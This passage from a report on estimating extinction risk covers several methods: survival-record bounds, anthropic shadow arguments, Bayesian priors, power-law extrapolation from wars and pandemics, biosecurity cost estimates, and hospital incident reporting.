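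| Record of survival | Annual risk below (modest confidence) | Annual risk below (near certainty) |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years, from the Ethiopian fossils | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years, from older fossils in Morocco | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years, for the whole genus *Homo* | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

An annual risk of 1 in 87,000 comes to about 0.1% over a century, and 1 in 14,000 comes to about 0.7%. The bounds cover all natural hazards together, including any that nobody has thought of, so analysts don't need to list the hazards and estimate each one.

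The figure of 1 in 870,000 needs more caution than the others. It is no more certain than 1 in 87,000, since both use the looser threshold, and it is lower only because the record is ten times as long. The longer record also changes the event from the extinction of *Homo sapiens* to the extinction of the whole genus *Homo*. The genus survived those 2 million years, but several of its species died out, including *Homo habilis* after about 700,000 years.

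Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also compared their bounds with other evidence. Estimates from fossils put the extinction rate of a typical mammal species at up to 1.8 per million years, or 1 in 560,000 per year, which is well within the bounds from the age of *Homo sapiens*. Asteroids at least five kilometres across strike about once in 6 million years. By one estimate, volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material occur every 17,000 years. If each of them caused extinction, that rate would exceed even the looser bound. But humans lived through a far larger eruption 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

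This reasoning applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined. A natural disease might spread further now than it did among scattered bands of hunters, because people travel more. The old record still helps a little, because anyone who claims that natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year has to believe that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times as dangerous as it used to be.

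### Eighty-one years with nuclear weapons

For a danger that humans created, the record begins when they invented it. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years without causing extinction, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/81, or about 3.7% a year. At that rate, the chance of extinction within a century would be 98%. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is that high, but they must base that view on something other than our survival so far. It would take 3,000 years without a catastrophe to bring the limit down to 1 in 1,000 a year.

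Even 81 years may be too long a count, because the first arsenals were probably too small to threaten everyone. If the count starts in 1960, the limit rises to 4.5%.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead split the nuclear risk into the chance of a war and the chance that a war would cause extinction. President John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 would end in extinction, the lower of Kennedy's odds implies a risk of 1 in 3,000 for that year. That is more than four times their strictest bound on all natural hazards combined. But Kennedy's odds were his personal judgment and the 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, so the comparison shows only that the nuclear risk could easily exceed the natural one. Analysts may get firmer evidence from false alarms and other near misses.

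A technology that is only a few years old offers less reassurance still. AI chatbots came into wide use at the end of 2022. For a record of four years the approximation 3/n no longer works, but the exact formula does:

1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 53%

Four years without a catastrophe are too few to rule out an annual risk of about one-half at 95% confidence. Counting models or hours of use instead of years would give a far lower upper limit, but only on the risk per model or per hour.

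The calculation also assumes that the danger is constant. A surgeon who has operated only on young, fit patients has learned little about the risk to frail ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that if the rate varies, the method gives an upper limit for the average rate over the whole period. When the danger is rising, that average is lower than the present rate.

Suppose a technology has existed for ten years without causing a catastrophe. That record limits the sum of the yearly catastrophe rates to about 3. If the rate is constant, it can be at most 0.3 a year, an annual probability of 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%. If the rate doubles every year, about half of the total falls in the latest year, so the limit is 1.5 for that year (a probability of 78%) and 3 for the coming year (95%). Another decade without a catastrophe would not lower the limits for the latest and coming years, because about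 half of the total would still fall in the latest year.

### Can survivors trust the record?

If a researcher asked former patients whether they had survived their operations, every reply would be yes, whatever the death rate. This is survivorship bias. Human survival seems to raise the same problem, because nobody could look back and find that humanity had died out. Bias that arises because only survivors can examine the record is called an observation selection effect.

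To see how much difference it might make, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues supposed that some further development, such as language, writing or science, had to occur before people could study their own past. They then recalculated the likelihood of a 200,000-year record, counting only those human species that reach this stage before dying out. They tried four assumptions about how long it takes:

- a single step with the same chance of occurring every year, such as a lucky mutation
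- a single step that becomes more likely over time, perhaps because the population grows
- several steps that have to occur in order
- a fixed waiting time with no element of chance

If the yearly chance is constant, the bias has an upper limit. Even if the step would normally take billions of years, the likelihood changes only from e^(−μt) to e^(−μt)(1 + μt). This loosens the bound of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 50,000, and the bound of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

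This happens because a high extinction rate leaves survivors very little time. Suppose human species typically die out within 1,000 years, while science takes a million years to develop on average. Almost all of them would die out before developing it. The few that developed it would have happened to do so early, after about 1,000 years, so their scientists would find a past of about that length. A past of 200,000 years would still be very surprising, so it remains good evidence against a high extinction rate.

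The result is similar if a step becomes more likely over time, or if there are several steps in sequence, as long as success can sometimes come early. With two steps, the lucky scientists would typically find a past of about 2,000 years. The bias becomes severe only when early success is almost impossible, as in one version with 16 steps, where the chance of reaching science within 100,000 years is less than 0.02%.

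If a species always needs τ years to produce scientists, none can produce them sooner, and every species with scientists has survived at least τ years, however dangerous its world. The likelihood becomes e^(−μ(t−τ)), so only the years after the wait count as evidence. A wait of 195,000 years leaves 5,000 years of evidence and weakens the bound from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 2,200, while a wait of 200,000 years leaves no evidence.

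Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find the fixed wait implausible. If the true extinction rate were 1 in 10,000 per year, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would be e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million. (They give 1 in 200 million, which doesn't change the argument.) Someone who believes humanity was that lucky has no good reason to rule out the much smaller luck of developing science early. They also point out that people in parts of Africa were making advanced tools and art as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe and western Asia. That shows the timing of cultural change can vary a great deal, though it is weaker evidence about the timing of scientific advances such as radiometric dating.

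### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that the bias also affects estimates of particular hazards. It uses the term "anthropic shadow" for the catastrophes that people could not find in their own past. For instance, geologists could not discover that an asteroid 100 kilometres across had struck within the last million years, because the impact would have left nobody alive.

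Ćirković and colleagues' simplest example is a giant volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of occurring in a given period and a 10% chance of leaving human survivors. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. Of the 550 planets that still have people, 50 have an eruption in their past, which is 9%. The true chance was 50%, or 5.5 times as high. This factor is larger for deadlier eruptions and grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero. They concluded that historical estimates deserve no confidence at all for events that nobody would survive.

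They accepted that the problem is smaller when the evidence comes from elsewhere. Astronomers can look for dangerous asteroids directly and count exploding stars in other galaxies.

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) had already looked for a way round the bias. Some people feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven might destroy the Earth. In the most extreme scenario, a collision would trigger vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions naturally and the Earth has survived them. Tegmark and Bostrom thought this gave a false sense of security, since observers always find themselves on a planet that has survived.

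Tegmark and Bostrom used the age of the Earth to estimate how often natural catastrophes could sterilise whole regions of space. If such catastrophes were frequent, few planets that formed late would last long enough to produce observers, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If the catastrophes came more often than once every 2.5 billion years, an observer would have less than a 5% chance of living on a planet that formed so late. At 99.9% confidence, the upper limit is about one catastrophe per billion years. Because natural collisions are at least 1,000 times as frequent as those in the particle collider they considered, the annual risk from the collider would be at most one in a trillion.

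This method covers only events that sterilise a planet and could happen without human involvement. It sets no limit on the risk of nuclear war or engineered diseases, as Tegmark and Bostrom acknowledged.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that humanity's survival is evidence of low extinction risk, with no survivorship bias to correct for. If someone seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none of them has died of a heart attack tells him nothing about the diet, because he chose people who had survived. If he had chosen ten people on the diet at random when they were young and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. Thomas thinks humanity is closer to the second case. People could not have observed their own extinction, but they were still more likely to survive if the risk was low than if it was high.

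The figure of 5.5 comes from leaving out that part of the evidence. Suppose each eruption has a 10% chance of leaving survivors, as before, and geologists find exactly one eruption in 11 periods. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11.

| Probability of the evidence | If the chance is 1 in 2 | If the chance is 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
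| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% |

Overall, the evidence favours 1 in 11, the rate the geologists observed, by about 72 to 1. The second row worried Ćirković and colleagues because, among survivors, a single eruption is about four times as likely if eruptions are common, so the low count seems to hide a high risk. But survival is 281 times as likely if eruptions are rare. The 10% chance of survival cancels out of the comparison, because each total contains exactly one survived eruption.

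Thomas makes the same criticism of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who counted only species that had developed science and so took our having developed it as given. Developing science requires survival, so it is evidence too. When Thomas includes it, the likelihood is again e^(−μt) multiplied by a constant, and the original bounds hold under all four assumptions, even the fixed wait. Tegmark and Bostrom's calculation is also unnecessary. Dividing the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang by three gives a lower bound of 4.5 billion years on the average time between sterilising events, which is stronger than their bound of 2.5 billion years at the same level of confidence.

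The remaining disagreement is about whether people may count their own existence as evidence that the risk is low. Thomas imagines Jill, a Martian alive today who has learned the Earth's history and who would exist even if an eruption had wiped out humanity long ago. Jill can treat human survival as evidence of low risk. Jack, on Earth, knows the same facts about both planets, except that he also knows he is Jack. Thomas sees no reason why that should change Jack's estimate of how often volcanoes erupt. Some philosophers hold that the number of observers who exist affects what a person should believe, and Thomas expects this part of the argument to be controversial. But defenders of the anthropic shadow need to explain why Jack and Jill should disagree, and the eruption example contains no reason for them to.

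The dispute also bears on whether surviving the Cold War is evidence that it was safe. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, an online essay, compares two worlds that it initially treats as equally likely. Humanity had a 1% chance of avoiding nuclear extinction in one and a 90% chance in the other. Survival then favours the safer world by 90 to 1. The essay gets this result even when it assumes that people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers who exist. The evidence is this strong only because one of the worlds is so dangerous. If the chances of survival were 90% and 99%, survival would favour the safer world by 1.1 to 1.

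The anthropic shadow makes little practical difference to what can be inferred about natural or nuclear hazards. The bounds on natural risk barely change unless science develops on a fixed timetable, and the limit on nuclear risk is too weak to be reassuring even if survivors can trust it.

### Starting from a prior

A more general objection to the rule of three is that it ignores everything except the count. A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a set of beliefs about how likely each possible level of risk is, and updates it with the data. When the data contain many events, different priors usually lead to similar answers. Winkler, Smith and Fryback show in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that this is not true when the count is zero.

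A prior can be expressed as a number of imaginary patients. If it is equivalent to *a* reactions among *m* patients, the estimated risk after *n* real patients without a reaction is *a*/(*m* + *n*). The prior for the new contrast agent was that it was probably about as dangerous as the old one, with a 95% chance of being less than five times as dangerous. This is equivalent to 0.042 reactions among 28 patients. After 167 real patients without a reaction, the estimated risk is 0.042/195, or 0.022%, and there is a 95% chance that the true risk is below 0.11%. The rule of three gave a limit of 1.8%, 16 times as high.

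A neutral prior does not remove this choice, because statisticians have several and they disagree. After ten patients without a reaction, the 95% upper limit on the risk can be anywhere from almost zero to 24%, depending on which neutral prior the analyst picks. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, found that only two of the common ones agree with the rule of three. One of these two treats every risk from 0% to 100% as equally likely. For a contrast agent, that means starting with an even chance that it harms more than half of all patients, which no doctor would believe. Switching to non-Bayesian methods may not help. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, looked for an acceptable treatment of zero counts in classical statistics and did not find one.

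By the same arithmetic, 81 years of survival with nuclear weapons can settle little about the risk of extinction. Someone who starts by treating every annual risk as equally likely in effect assumes they have seen one extinction in two years, and after 81 years of survival their estimate is 1/83, or 1.2% a year. Someone who starts with an estimate of 1 in 10,000, equivalent to having seen 0.1 extinctions in 1,000 years, ends with 1 in 10,810. The first estimate is 130 times the second, though both people have used the whole record correctly. Surviving 81 years is only 2.2 times as likely at an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 as at 1 in 100, so the record gives neither person much reason to adopt the other's estimate.

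The record for natural hazards is much stronger. After 200,000 years, the same two priors would give about 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 2 million, which still differ tenfold but are both small. To believe in an annual risk above 1 in 14,000, a person would have to initially favour such rates over very low ones by about a million to one.

An upper limit can also mislead people who use it to be cautious. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives a high limit for the rate of false alarms, and using that limit made a serious illness look less likely than it was. It implies only about a 2% chance that Casey was ill, whereas a prior based on what medical experts knew about the test gives 5.3%.

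Governments could make a similar mistake if they ranked existential risks by their upper limits. The newest technology would always come first, however harmless it was, because it has the shortest record. Eypasch and colleagues warned surgeons that a small series has a higher upper limit than a large one, but that this does not make the operation more dangerous.

Winkler and colleagues could base their prior for the new contrast agent on the known risk of the old one. Nuclear weapons and advanced AI have no predecessor with a measured rate of causing extinction, so a prior for them has to draw on other evidence, such as the death tolls of smaller wars and pandemics or expert opinion.

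## Extrapolating from smaller pandemics and wars

Pandemics and wars have killed anywhere from dozens of people to more than 100 million, so analysts can study their death tolls even though no human extinction has occurred. They fit a curve to show how quickly disasters become rarer as they grow, then extend it to sizes beyond any on record. The statistics of such extremes is called extreme value theory, and Dutch engineers have used it to decide how high to build sea dykes.

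Public health researchers usually extrapolate only a little beyond their data. *Applications of Extreme Value Theory in Public Health* fits a curve to deaths from pneumonia and influenza between 1979 and 2011. The highest annual death rate in that period was 12 per 100,000 people, and the curve gives a 3% chance each year of exceeding it. Extinction would require a death rate more than 8,000 times as high.

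### Heavy tails and the tail exponent

The median interstate war since 1823 caused 7,900 battle deaths, and the Second World War caused 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many. A distribution like this has a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are rare but much more common than in a bell curve. Averages are unreliable because a few events dominate them. One published estimate put deaths from outbreaks since 1918 at 3.3 million a year, but *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* points out that the 1918 influenza alone made the figure almost ten times as high as it would otherwise have been.

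The usual model of a very heavy tail is a power law. Above some threshold u, the chance that an event kills more than x people is:

P(deaths > x) = (u/x)^α

The number α is the tail exponent. If it is 0.5, events become about three times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) found that a power law with an exponent of 0.53 fits the 51 largest wars between 1823 and 2003, all with more than 7,000 battle deaths. Other estimates, according to *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019), range from about 0.5 to 0.7, depending on the dates and types of war. (Both papers add one to these numbers because they use a different form of the equation.)

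That range looks narrow, but it matters more the further the curve goes. Suppose a war has already killed 10,000 people:

| Chance that it kills more than | If α is 0.5 | If α is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 5 |
| 10 million | 1 in 32 | 1 in 126 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 316 | 1 in 3,162 |

The two exponents nearly agree about wars of a common size and differ tenfold about a war that kills a billion people.

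Extrapolation would be safer if researchers knew what process produces the curve. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, studied battle deaths year by year from 1946 to 2008. A war can become very large by starting with intense fighting, lasting a long time or escalating. Their models could not reproduce the largest wars without escalation. In civil wars, deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold from one year to the next as to fall tenfold. But the largest civil wars tended to wind down, whereas interstate wars carried a persistent risk of further escalation. The evidence on interstate wars is thin because only 18 in the data lasted more than a year. Escalation takes soldiers, weapons and money, so a process that explains wars with millions of deaths need not extend to wars with billions.

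### Epidemics since 1600

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021), the most thorough study of epidemics, covers 395 epidemics that began and ended between 1600 and 1945. It excludes later ones because vaccines and modern treatments had changed how epidemics end. For each epidemic with a known death toll, it calculates intensity, which is deaths per year divided by the world's population. The 1918 influenza had an intensity of 5.7 deaths per 1,000 people per year.

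The intensities fitted a curve whose tail is a power law with an exponent of 0.71. The fit changed little when Marani and colleagues altered each recorded intensity at random by up to 50%. The number of epidemics per year was much less stable, varying ninefold over the period, so they kept the curve fixed but let the rate of new epidemics change. At the rate of 2000–2019, they expect an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza once every 400 years on average. At the rate around 1918, the interval was 91 years. If environmental change triples the present rate at which new diseases emerge, the interval will be 127 years.

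Marani and colleagues also gave a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in a 100-year lifetime. That figure is for a hypothetical COVID-19 with no lockdowns or other countermeasures, which they assumed would have killed eight times as many people. They estimated that a pandemic with COVID-19's official death toll would occur on average every 59 years, which implies a lifetime chance of 82%. But the official count was too low. McLaughlin and Beck (2025), in *Managing and mitigating future public health risks*, cite an estimate of 18.2 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, or 9.1 million a year, compared with the 2.5 million a year that Marani and colleagues used. On the same curve, a pandemic that deadly would occur less than once a century.

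In a conference abstract with the same title, Marani and colleagues took the curve much further. They estimated that a pandemic killing most of the world's population would now occur at least once in 12,000 years on average. The exponent gives a similar answer. Killing half of humanity in one year would take an intensity 88 times that of the 1918 influenza, the most intense epidemic in their data:

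88^0.71 ≈ 24 times as rare

24 × 400 years ≈ 9,600 years

No observations support the curve across that 88-fold gap. If pandemics had caused extinction at a steady rate of once in 12,000 years, humanity would have had almost no chance of lasting 200,000 years. So either nearly all pandemics of the size the curve implies at that rate would leave survivors, or they are rarer than it implies, or the danger has grown.

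### The dispute over pandemic deaths

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, measured epidemics by total deaths instead of intensity. They studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least about 1,000 people. The average toll was 4.9 million and the median was 76,000. Four events (the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian, the 1918 influenza and HIV/AIDS) account for about four-fifths of the deaths.

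A power law with an exponent of 1 or less has an infinite average, which is impossible for deaths in a finite population. Cirillo and Taleb therefore capped deaths at the world population of 7.7 billion. They transformed the data so that ordinary tolls hardly changed but tolls near the cap stretched towards infinity. They then fitted a curve, which had a tail exponent of about 0.62, and reversed the transformation. For pandemics that kill more than 200,000 people, the curve gives an average of 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record. They concluded that pandemics pose a "potentially existential risk" and that governments should plan for the extremes instead of the average.

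Their practical advice is sound for any heavy-tailed hazard, but by their own standard error the exponent could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.7. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, fits them as well as a power law does. Its tail is also heavy, but eventually falls faster than any power law. Corral also found that the exponent rose with the death toll at which the tail was taken to begin, from 0.34 for epidemics with more than 33,000 deaths to 0.45 for those with more than 360,000 and above 1 for the very largest. The exponent would rise like this if the distribution were log-normal, but would stay roughly constant under a true power law.

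The choice between the curves matters most for the largest disasters. Corral's power law gives a chance of about 1 in 100 that an epidemic will kill 5 billion people, while the log-normal curve gives about 1 in 1,800. Corral used COVID-19 as an example when it had killed about a million people. Past epidemics that reached a million deaths killed an average of 21 million. The log-normal curve gives an expected final toll of 109 million, and a power law with an exponent below 1 gives an infinite one.

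The data also have gaps. They include only one epidemic between 737 and 1485, the Black Death, and Corral easily found ten missing Spanish epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths. Cirillo and Taleb had tested their result by deleting up to seven epidemics at random, but this cannot correct for a list that favours famous disasters. The log-normal curve still implies enormous risks, and Corral did not conclude that pandemics are safe. There are theoretical reasons to expect a power law, but 72 incomplete records are not enough to determine which curve is right.

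### From biological attacks to extinction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, extended the extrapolation to human extinction. To judge whether spending money to prevent the worst biological attacks was worthwhile, they estimated the risk in three ways.

The first was an informal survey of experts. The second started from a risk assessment of research on dangerous pathogens, which implied a 0.016% to 0.8% annual chance of a pandemic from an accident or deliberate misuse. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end in extinction, a number they called "somewhat arbitrary".

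The third was a power law. Earlier research had found an exponent of about 0.5 for terrorist attacks with chemical or biological weapons. At one attack a year, and if a tenth of the attacks that killed more than 5 billion people led to extinction, the annual risk would be:

(5 billion)^−0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 1.4 in a million

A similar calculation for wars used an exponent of 0.41, one new war every two years and a 10% chance that biological weapons would be responsible for a toll that high. It gave 0.5 in a million.

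The $250 billion programme whose cost Thorstad recalculated would strengthen health systems over a century. To find the cost of saving a year of life, Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that extinction would eliminate 10¹⁶ years of future life. They calculated a second set of costs by discounting future benefits by 5% a year, which leaves mainly the benefits to people alive now and in the near future.

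| Method | Extinction risk per century | Cost per year of life | Cost with 5% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Research accidents and misuse | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Power law | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

Rich countries typically consider it reasonable to pay up to $100,000 for a year of healthy life. The programme looks cheap under all three methods without discounting, though Thorstad's corrections would raise the costs considerably. With discounting, it looks cheap only under the survey method. Even with discounting, Millett and Snyder-Beattie found that preventing extinction was a better use of biosecurity money than preventing small attacks, because small attacks kill so few people.

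The highest and lowest risks in the table differ by a factor of more than 12,000. The narrow range for the power law is misleading because the formula assumes that the curve holds from the first death upwards, whereas the 2019 study of interstate wars fitted its curve only above 7,061 deaths. If the curve starts there, with that study's exponent of 0.53, about one war in 2,300 would kill more than 5 billion people, compared with Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figure of one in 10,000.

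### From most people to everyone

A power law has no cutoff at the size of the human population. With an exponent of 0.5, 79% of events that killed more than 5 billion people would also kill more than 8 billion, which is everyone. Millett and Snyder-Beattie therefore had to replace the curve with an assumed 10% probability for the last step, from 5 billion deaths to extinction. The survey they used suggests how much this probability could vary. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports that the median respondent gave a 5% chance that a natural pandemic would kill more than a billion people by 2100 and a 0.05% chance that one would cause extinction, a ratio of 100 to 1. For engineered pandemics, the figures were 10% and 2%, a ratio of 5 to 1.

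Natural pandemics are probably less likely to cause extinction than a curve extrapolated from smaller pandemics implies, because the disease would have to reach isolated communities and kill even people with rare genetic resistance. The Western Abenaki, a Native American people, lost 98% of their population to European diseases and still had survivors. If the world lost the same proportion today, about 160 million people would remain alive.

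Evolution may also limit how dangerous a natural pathogen becomes, because one that kills its hosts quickly often has less opportunity to spread. Some diseases kill almost all untreated patients, and others have infected more than 95% of a population, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie know of none that combines the worst traits. Disease contributed to 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008, according to a study that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite. Most of the recorded cases Millett and Snyder-Beattie found involved amphibians, and the only mammal was a rat confined to Christmas Island.

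People also take precautions when an epidemic becomes severe, which may partly explain the heavy tail in the historical record. In a simple model that Corral describes, an epidemic dies out if each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, and can grow without limit if the number is above one. As deaths mount, precautions push the number down towards one. At exactly one, the model produces a power law with an exponent of 0.5. If this explanation is right, the curve would change if people responded faster than they did in the past, or if a disease spread widely before anyone noticed it.

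All of these limits could fail for an engineered pathogen. The trade-offs of natural selection would not bind its designer, who might intend it to defeat medical countermeasures. Every epidemic in Marani and colleagues' data began before genetic engineering existed, so their curve describes a different process, and its exponent is not evidence that the risk from engineered pathogens is high or low. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that their historical models leave out technology that makes advanced biological weapons easier to build, which they consider the main source of future risk.

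### How strong the evidence is

Even for natural pandemics, the historical record may be a poor guide. Earlier analysts had reasoned that globally catastrophic natural pandemics must be rare because history contains almost none. In *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk*, Manheim (2018) objected that they had ignored selection biases in the historical data and changes over time in the causes of pandemics. The ninefold variation that Marani and colleagues later found in the rate of epidemics supports the second objection. Manheim concluded that the probability is more uncertain than those analysts had believed, not that it is high.

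ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins's 2025 review compares the evidence for other hazards. The evidence is best for natural hazards, where scientists can at least estimate how often the triggering event occurs.

| Hazard | Evidence on frequency | Evidence that it could cause extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Vast lava flows | Once in 20–30 million years | Linked to three past mass extinctions |
| Largest volcanic eruptions | Once in 60,000 to 6 million years | Volcanologists doubt that one eruption could do it |
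| Nearby exploding stars and gamma-ray bursts | Once in 250–500 million years | Could severely deplete the ozone layer |
| Climate change | Warming is under way, but its extremes are uncertain | Direct risk appears very low, but few researchers have studied the worst cases |

No past events are comparable to engineered pandemics or advanced AI, so estimates of their risk rest mainly on expert judgement. According to the review, Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered extinction from engineered pandemics extremely unlikely, while the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from them at 1 in 30 this century. Ord's estimate is more than 200 times the highest of the power-law estimates. More historical data could not settle this disagreement, which is about how future technology will differ from the past.

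ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think extinction is most plausible when several disasters combine. A nuclear war might leave survivors unable to contain a pandemic, for example, or a pandemic might interrupt supplies of food and power. Curves fitted separately to pandemics and to wars would miss this danger even if each were accurate, because they don't show how one disaster changes the severity of the next.

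## Incident reports, near misses and investigations

Death tolls measure the scale of past disasters but not their causes. To learn about causes, hospitals ask staff to report accidents and near misses, then investigate some of them. Airlines and nuclear power stations do the same, and some governments now require AI companies to do so too. The method looks promising for existential risks because people survive a near miss and can study it.

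### From report to corrective action

A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug, or notices the mistake just in time, fills in a form saying what happened. Shaikh (2022), in *Strategies and Approaches for Investigating Patient Safety Events*, says the hospital should then keep the nurse's name confidential, review the report quickly and later tell the nurse what it did about the problem.

Hospitals can't investigate every report, so they have to sort them. *RCA2*, a guide from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, includes a step for ranking events, including near misses, by risk. The most serious events call for a root cause analysis, which is an investigation into why something went wrong and how to keep it from happening again. The main accreditor of American hospitals has required these analyses since 1997, according to PSNet, a patient safety website run by the US health department.

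A team drawn from several professions interviews the staff involved, reads the records and reconstructs the sequence of events. It may sort the possible causes on a fishbone diagram, which has a branch for each category, such as equipment or training. The team is supposed to look for weaknesses in the system instead of blaming an individual, and then list corrective actions.

*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a hospital's investigation after a surgeon put the wrong lens in a patient's eye. The investigators found that two lenses had been in the operating room, one brought in by an assistant, and that the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol making the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, set up a training programme and put up a poster about double checks. A year later, another patient at the same hospital received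 the wrong lens, which the surgeon had chosen.

### What staff reports miss

In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) compared staff reports with reviews of 795 patient records from three American hospitals with strong safety programmes. Reviewers looked for triggers, such as a dose of an antidote, and then checked whether care had harmed the patient. Record review, an automated search of discharge codes and the hospitals' own reporting systems together found 393 adverse events, of which the reporting systems contained four.

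*To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, a Dutch study by Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011), had a similar result. Reviewers found 498 adverse events in 14 hospitals. Staff had reported ten of them, and complaints and legal claims from patients brought the total to 18. Staff had filed 353 reports about patients in the sample, but only 12 concerned an adverse event that the reviewers had found.

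US government inspectors later found a smaller gap. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* checked whether hospitals had recorded harm that the inspectors had already identified among Medicare patients. Hospitals had missed 49% of 266 events, and the inspectors could not tell for another 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. In 2012 the figure for missed events had been 86%, according to HHS OIG. But the inspectors counted an event as captured if it appeared in any of a hospital's systems, and most captured events were found through record reviews or patient monitoring, so the improvement doesn't show that staff report more than they used to.

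In nearly half of the missed cases, staff had not thought of the event as harm. Near misses are even easier to overlook. In *Fix and forget or fix and report*, Hewitt and Chreim (2015) interviewed 40 practitioners at an Ontario hospital. When they could solve a problem on the spot, most did so without reporting it. They thought near misses weren't worth reporting because nobody had been hurt.

This is why a count of reports is not a rate. The number of reports depends on two unknowns:

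reports = events × share of events that staff report

A rise in incident reports does not necessarily mean that errors rose, because staff may be reporting a larger share of them. Suppose staff report 100 drug errors one year and 150 the next. If they reported 2% of errors in the first year and 3% in the second, there were 5,000 errors in both years. If they instead reported 4% in the second year, errors fell to 3,750. Macrae (2015), in *The problem with incident reporting*, adds that a fall in reports is just as ambiguous, because staff may have grown used to a problem or tired of reporting it.

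Reports can come close to a full count when the event is hard to overlook. One study estimated that US aviation authorities receive reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Even then, calculating a collision rate also requires the number of flights.

### Why investigations often change little

Macrae argues that hospitals should use incident reports as aviation does, to start investigations, rather than try to turn them into better statistics. The symbol of aviation's approach is the "orange wire": if a mechanic finds a defective wire in one aircraft, airlines everywhere should soon be checking theirs. Macrae argues that health care adopted the reporting but not the investigators. About a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents reported to England's national system were falls, most of which taught nobody anything new. Macrae would rather have fewer reports about more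 surprising events, each followed by a proper inquiry. Macrae adds that publicising a danger leads more people to notice and report it, which makes the count unreliable but helps investigators.

Peerally and colleagues find that the investigations are often poor as well. The name "root cause analysis" suggests a single cause. Local staff usually run the inquiry, without professional training in accident investigation, and may stop at a cause that is convenient for everybody. They tend to recommend reminders and training, which are weaker than redesigning equipment. Hospitals carry out only 45% to 70% of the recommended actions. A hospital that traces an accident to a badly designed device has little power over the manufacturer.

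The inspectors' figures support this. Of the 48 captured events about which they had enough information, hospitals had investigated 17 and made changes after 11. NHS England has since replaced its rules with the *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework*, which abolished the separate category of "serious incident" and its threshold so that hospitals can choose what to investigate by what they might learn. It is too early to call this a success. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (2026) notes that, at least in mental health care, few studies have tested whether such investigations lead to improvements that reduce harm.

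Investigation can still be useful. Anaesthesia became far safer partly because clinicians studied their mishaps. The benefit came from the changes they made afterwards, and they had thousands of further operations in which to see whether those changes worked.

### Do small failures predict large ones?

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. Safety managers drew this as a triangle, and many concluded that preventing the small accidents would also prevent the large ones, which is true only if both have the same causes.

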